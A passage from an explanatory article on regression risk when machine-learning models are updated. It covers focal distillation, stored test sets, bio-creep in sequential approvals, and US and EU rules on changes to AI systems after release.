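α + β if the old model got the example right, and α if it did not.

They tested it by training the same type of network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs:

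| Method | Error rate of the new model | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles as both old and new models | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The ensembles did better on both measures, but they take far more computation to run.

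No correct answers changed in this experiment, so it does not show how the method handles real drift. The formula still looks promising, because if α is zero and the training labels are current, the new model copies the old one only where the old answer is still correct. It could then drop the store-team rule while staying close to the old model on recalls, but the training data would have to include recalls, which the retailer's did not.

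### Stored tests for rare groups

The engineers cannot build the recall tests from the retailer's recent traffic either, so they have to use old recall messages that the safety team has checked.

A perfect score on a small stored set is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the new model routes all 20 recall messages correctly, its true error rate on recalls could still be 14%, because a model with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. With 300 messages, the corresponding error rate is 1%. Both calculations assume that the messages are a random sample of future recalls, so 300 complaints about one heater would not be enough.

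The engineers also need to keep these messages out of the training data. Even then, if they build 20 candidate models and release the one that scores best on the same 300 messages, part of its advantage will be luck. Testing the chosen model on a second set of messages, left unopened until just before release, gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the retailer accepts an update if its accuracy on recalls is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. On a stored set of 200 messages, that allows each update to get only four more messages wrong. Twelve such updates in a row could each pass the test and together lower accuracy from 95% to 71%.

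Drug researchers use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline in effectiveness that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same danger in medical software, where manufacturers can propose new versions far more often than drug companies can propose new drugs.

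One study simulated classifiers scored on sensitivity and specificity. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

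The table gives averages over 50 runs. The number of versions includes the original:

| Rule for approving an update | Versions approved, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
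| Compare with every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When each new version was compared only with the last one, sensitivity gradually fell by about seven points. Comparing with the original version instead almost eliminated this decline. But this rule did badly when the original was weak and later versions improved on it, because a new version could lose most of that improvement and still beat the original. In the second simulation, the rule approved 43 versions on average, and their quality rose and fell with the quality of the proposals.

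Feng and colleagues' remedy is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far. They also limit the risk of error across tests, so that the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps stays below a chosen limit (0.2 in the simulations). This rule did well in both simulations, but it is slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under this rule, 77.1% when each proposal was compared with the last version, and 79.0% when every proposal was approved.

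These simulations show that a rule can permit bio-creep, but they don't measure how often manufacturers' updates cause it. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) emphasizes this limitation and proposes methods for changing data. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of old and new models keep reversing over time, their rule had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating, because bad updates looked good when tested. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

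The retailer's engineers can use the stable set to compare each new model's recall routes with those of every earlier version, because the recall rule has not changed. For returns, versions from before the policy change are no longer a useful standard, so the new model needs its own target on the changed set.

### When the stable set goes out of date

Comparison with old versions is reliable only if the labels in the stable set are correct, and those can become obsolete too. Suppose that 3% of the rules behind a stable set change each year and nobody updates the labels. After three years, a model that follows every current rule would score about 91%, while a model frozen since the start could score 100%. With a pass mark of 93%, the retailer would reject the correct model and keep the outdated one.

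The people who own a rule should decide when its test labels change. For recalls, that means the safety team, who know where the messages should go. The engineers should not decide alone, because they have an incentive to call a label outdated when their model fails on it. The record of each revision should include the old label, the new one, the date it took effect, the reason and the person responsible.

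When a rule changes, its items move to the changed set for the next release. They can return to the stable set afterward with their new labels. The engineers should then rescore the stored earlier versions, because otherwise a drop between versions might reflect the new labels instead of a worse model. The stable set also needs scheduled reviews, because people may not think to check it when a policy changes.

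Removing items needs as much care as relabeling them. The retailer may have stopped selling a heater years ago, but recall messages about it remain useful while customers still own one.

### Restoring the old version

To restore a model, engineers need the code that prepared its inputs, the settings it ran with and the test results that justified its release, as well as a stored copy of its old parameters. To restore a system of written notes, they need the superseded notes and their dates.

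Restoring an old model discards any real improvement in the new one. If the retailer restores the old model to handle recalls correctly again, it also restores the obsolete returns rule, and errors rise from 775 to 3,200 per 10,000 requests. It would be better to restore the old model only partially. The engineers could run both models, sending a message to the safety team whenever the old model would and using the new model for everything else. If the old model seldom mistakes other requests for recalls, this would cut errors to about 500.

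Restoration also cannot undo what happened in the meantime. Some customers with dangerous heaters will have waited for the wrong team. If the retailer's records list that team as the correct route, the system will learn the mistake again in the next training run, so the engineers also have to correct those records.

### Changes after release in US law

Regulators of medical software can authorize only the version they examined or a system that keeps learning. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls this choice the update problem. Patients miss out on improvements under the first option, while the second may expose them to risks that did not exist when the regulators examined the system.

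Congress wrote the *predetermined change control plan* into US law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes together with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan, changes consistent with it need no new application.

FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

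An earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, has the same three parts and gives detailed recommendations that correspond closely to authority, scope and testing:

- The plan should list a limited number of specific changes and link each one to a test.
- It should state which changes software will make automatically. FDA will consider such changes, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.
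- The manufacturer should compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version.
- Tests should cover performance that was not supposed to change but might have.
- If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change.

FDA also asks how manufacturers will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, which high-risk patient groups they will test separately, and whether they will remove obsolete data. This guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may be selling the device illegally.

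The statute also limits which version of a device can serve as a reference. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They may compare it only with the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. FDA explained in 2024 that a modified device can serve as the comparison once it has been through a later clearance. Because the reference can move only after a review, it is harder for a series of unreviewed changes to lower the standard.

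Other regulators may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In an August discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, FDA (2026) asked for comments on monitoring after release and other topics, but set no rules.

### Changes after release in EU law

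The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems need a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

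Both laws thus make it easier to carry out changes specified beforehand. This suits routine retraining on new data of the same kind. It helps less with unforeseen real drift, because a provider can plan how to test a new rule but often cannot specify the rule in advance.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This requirement would cover a lender whose model learns only from the applicants it accepted, if the rejections were biased. It less clearly covers the sepsis model, whose warnings were accurate.

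As of December 2026, these high-risk rules do not yet apply. The law firm Cooley explains that they were due to start in August, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.
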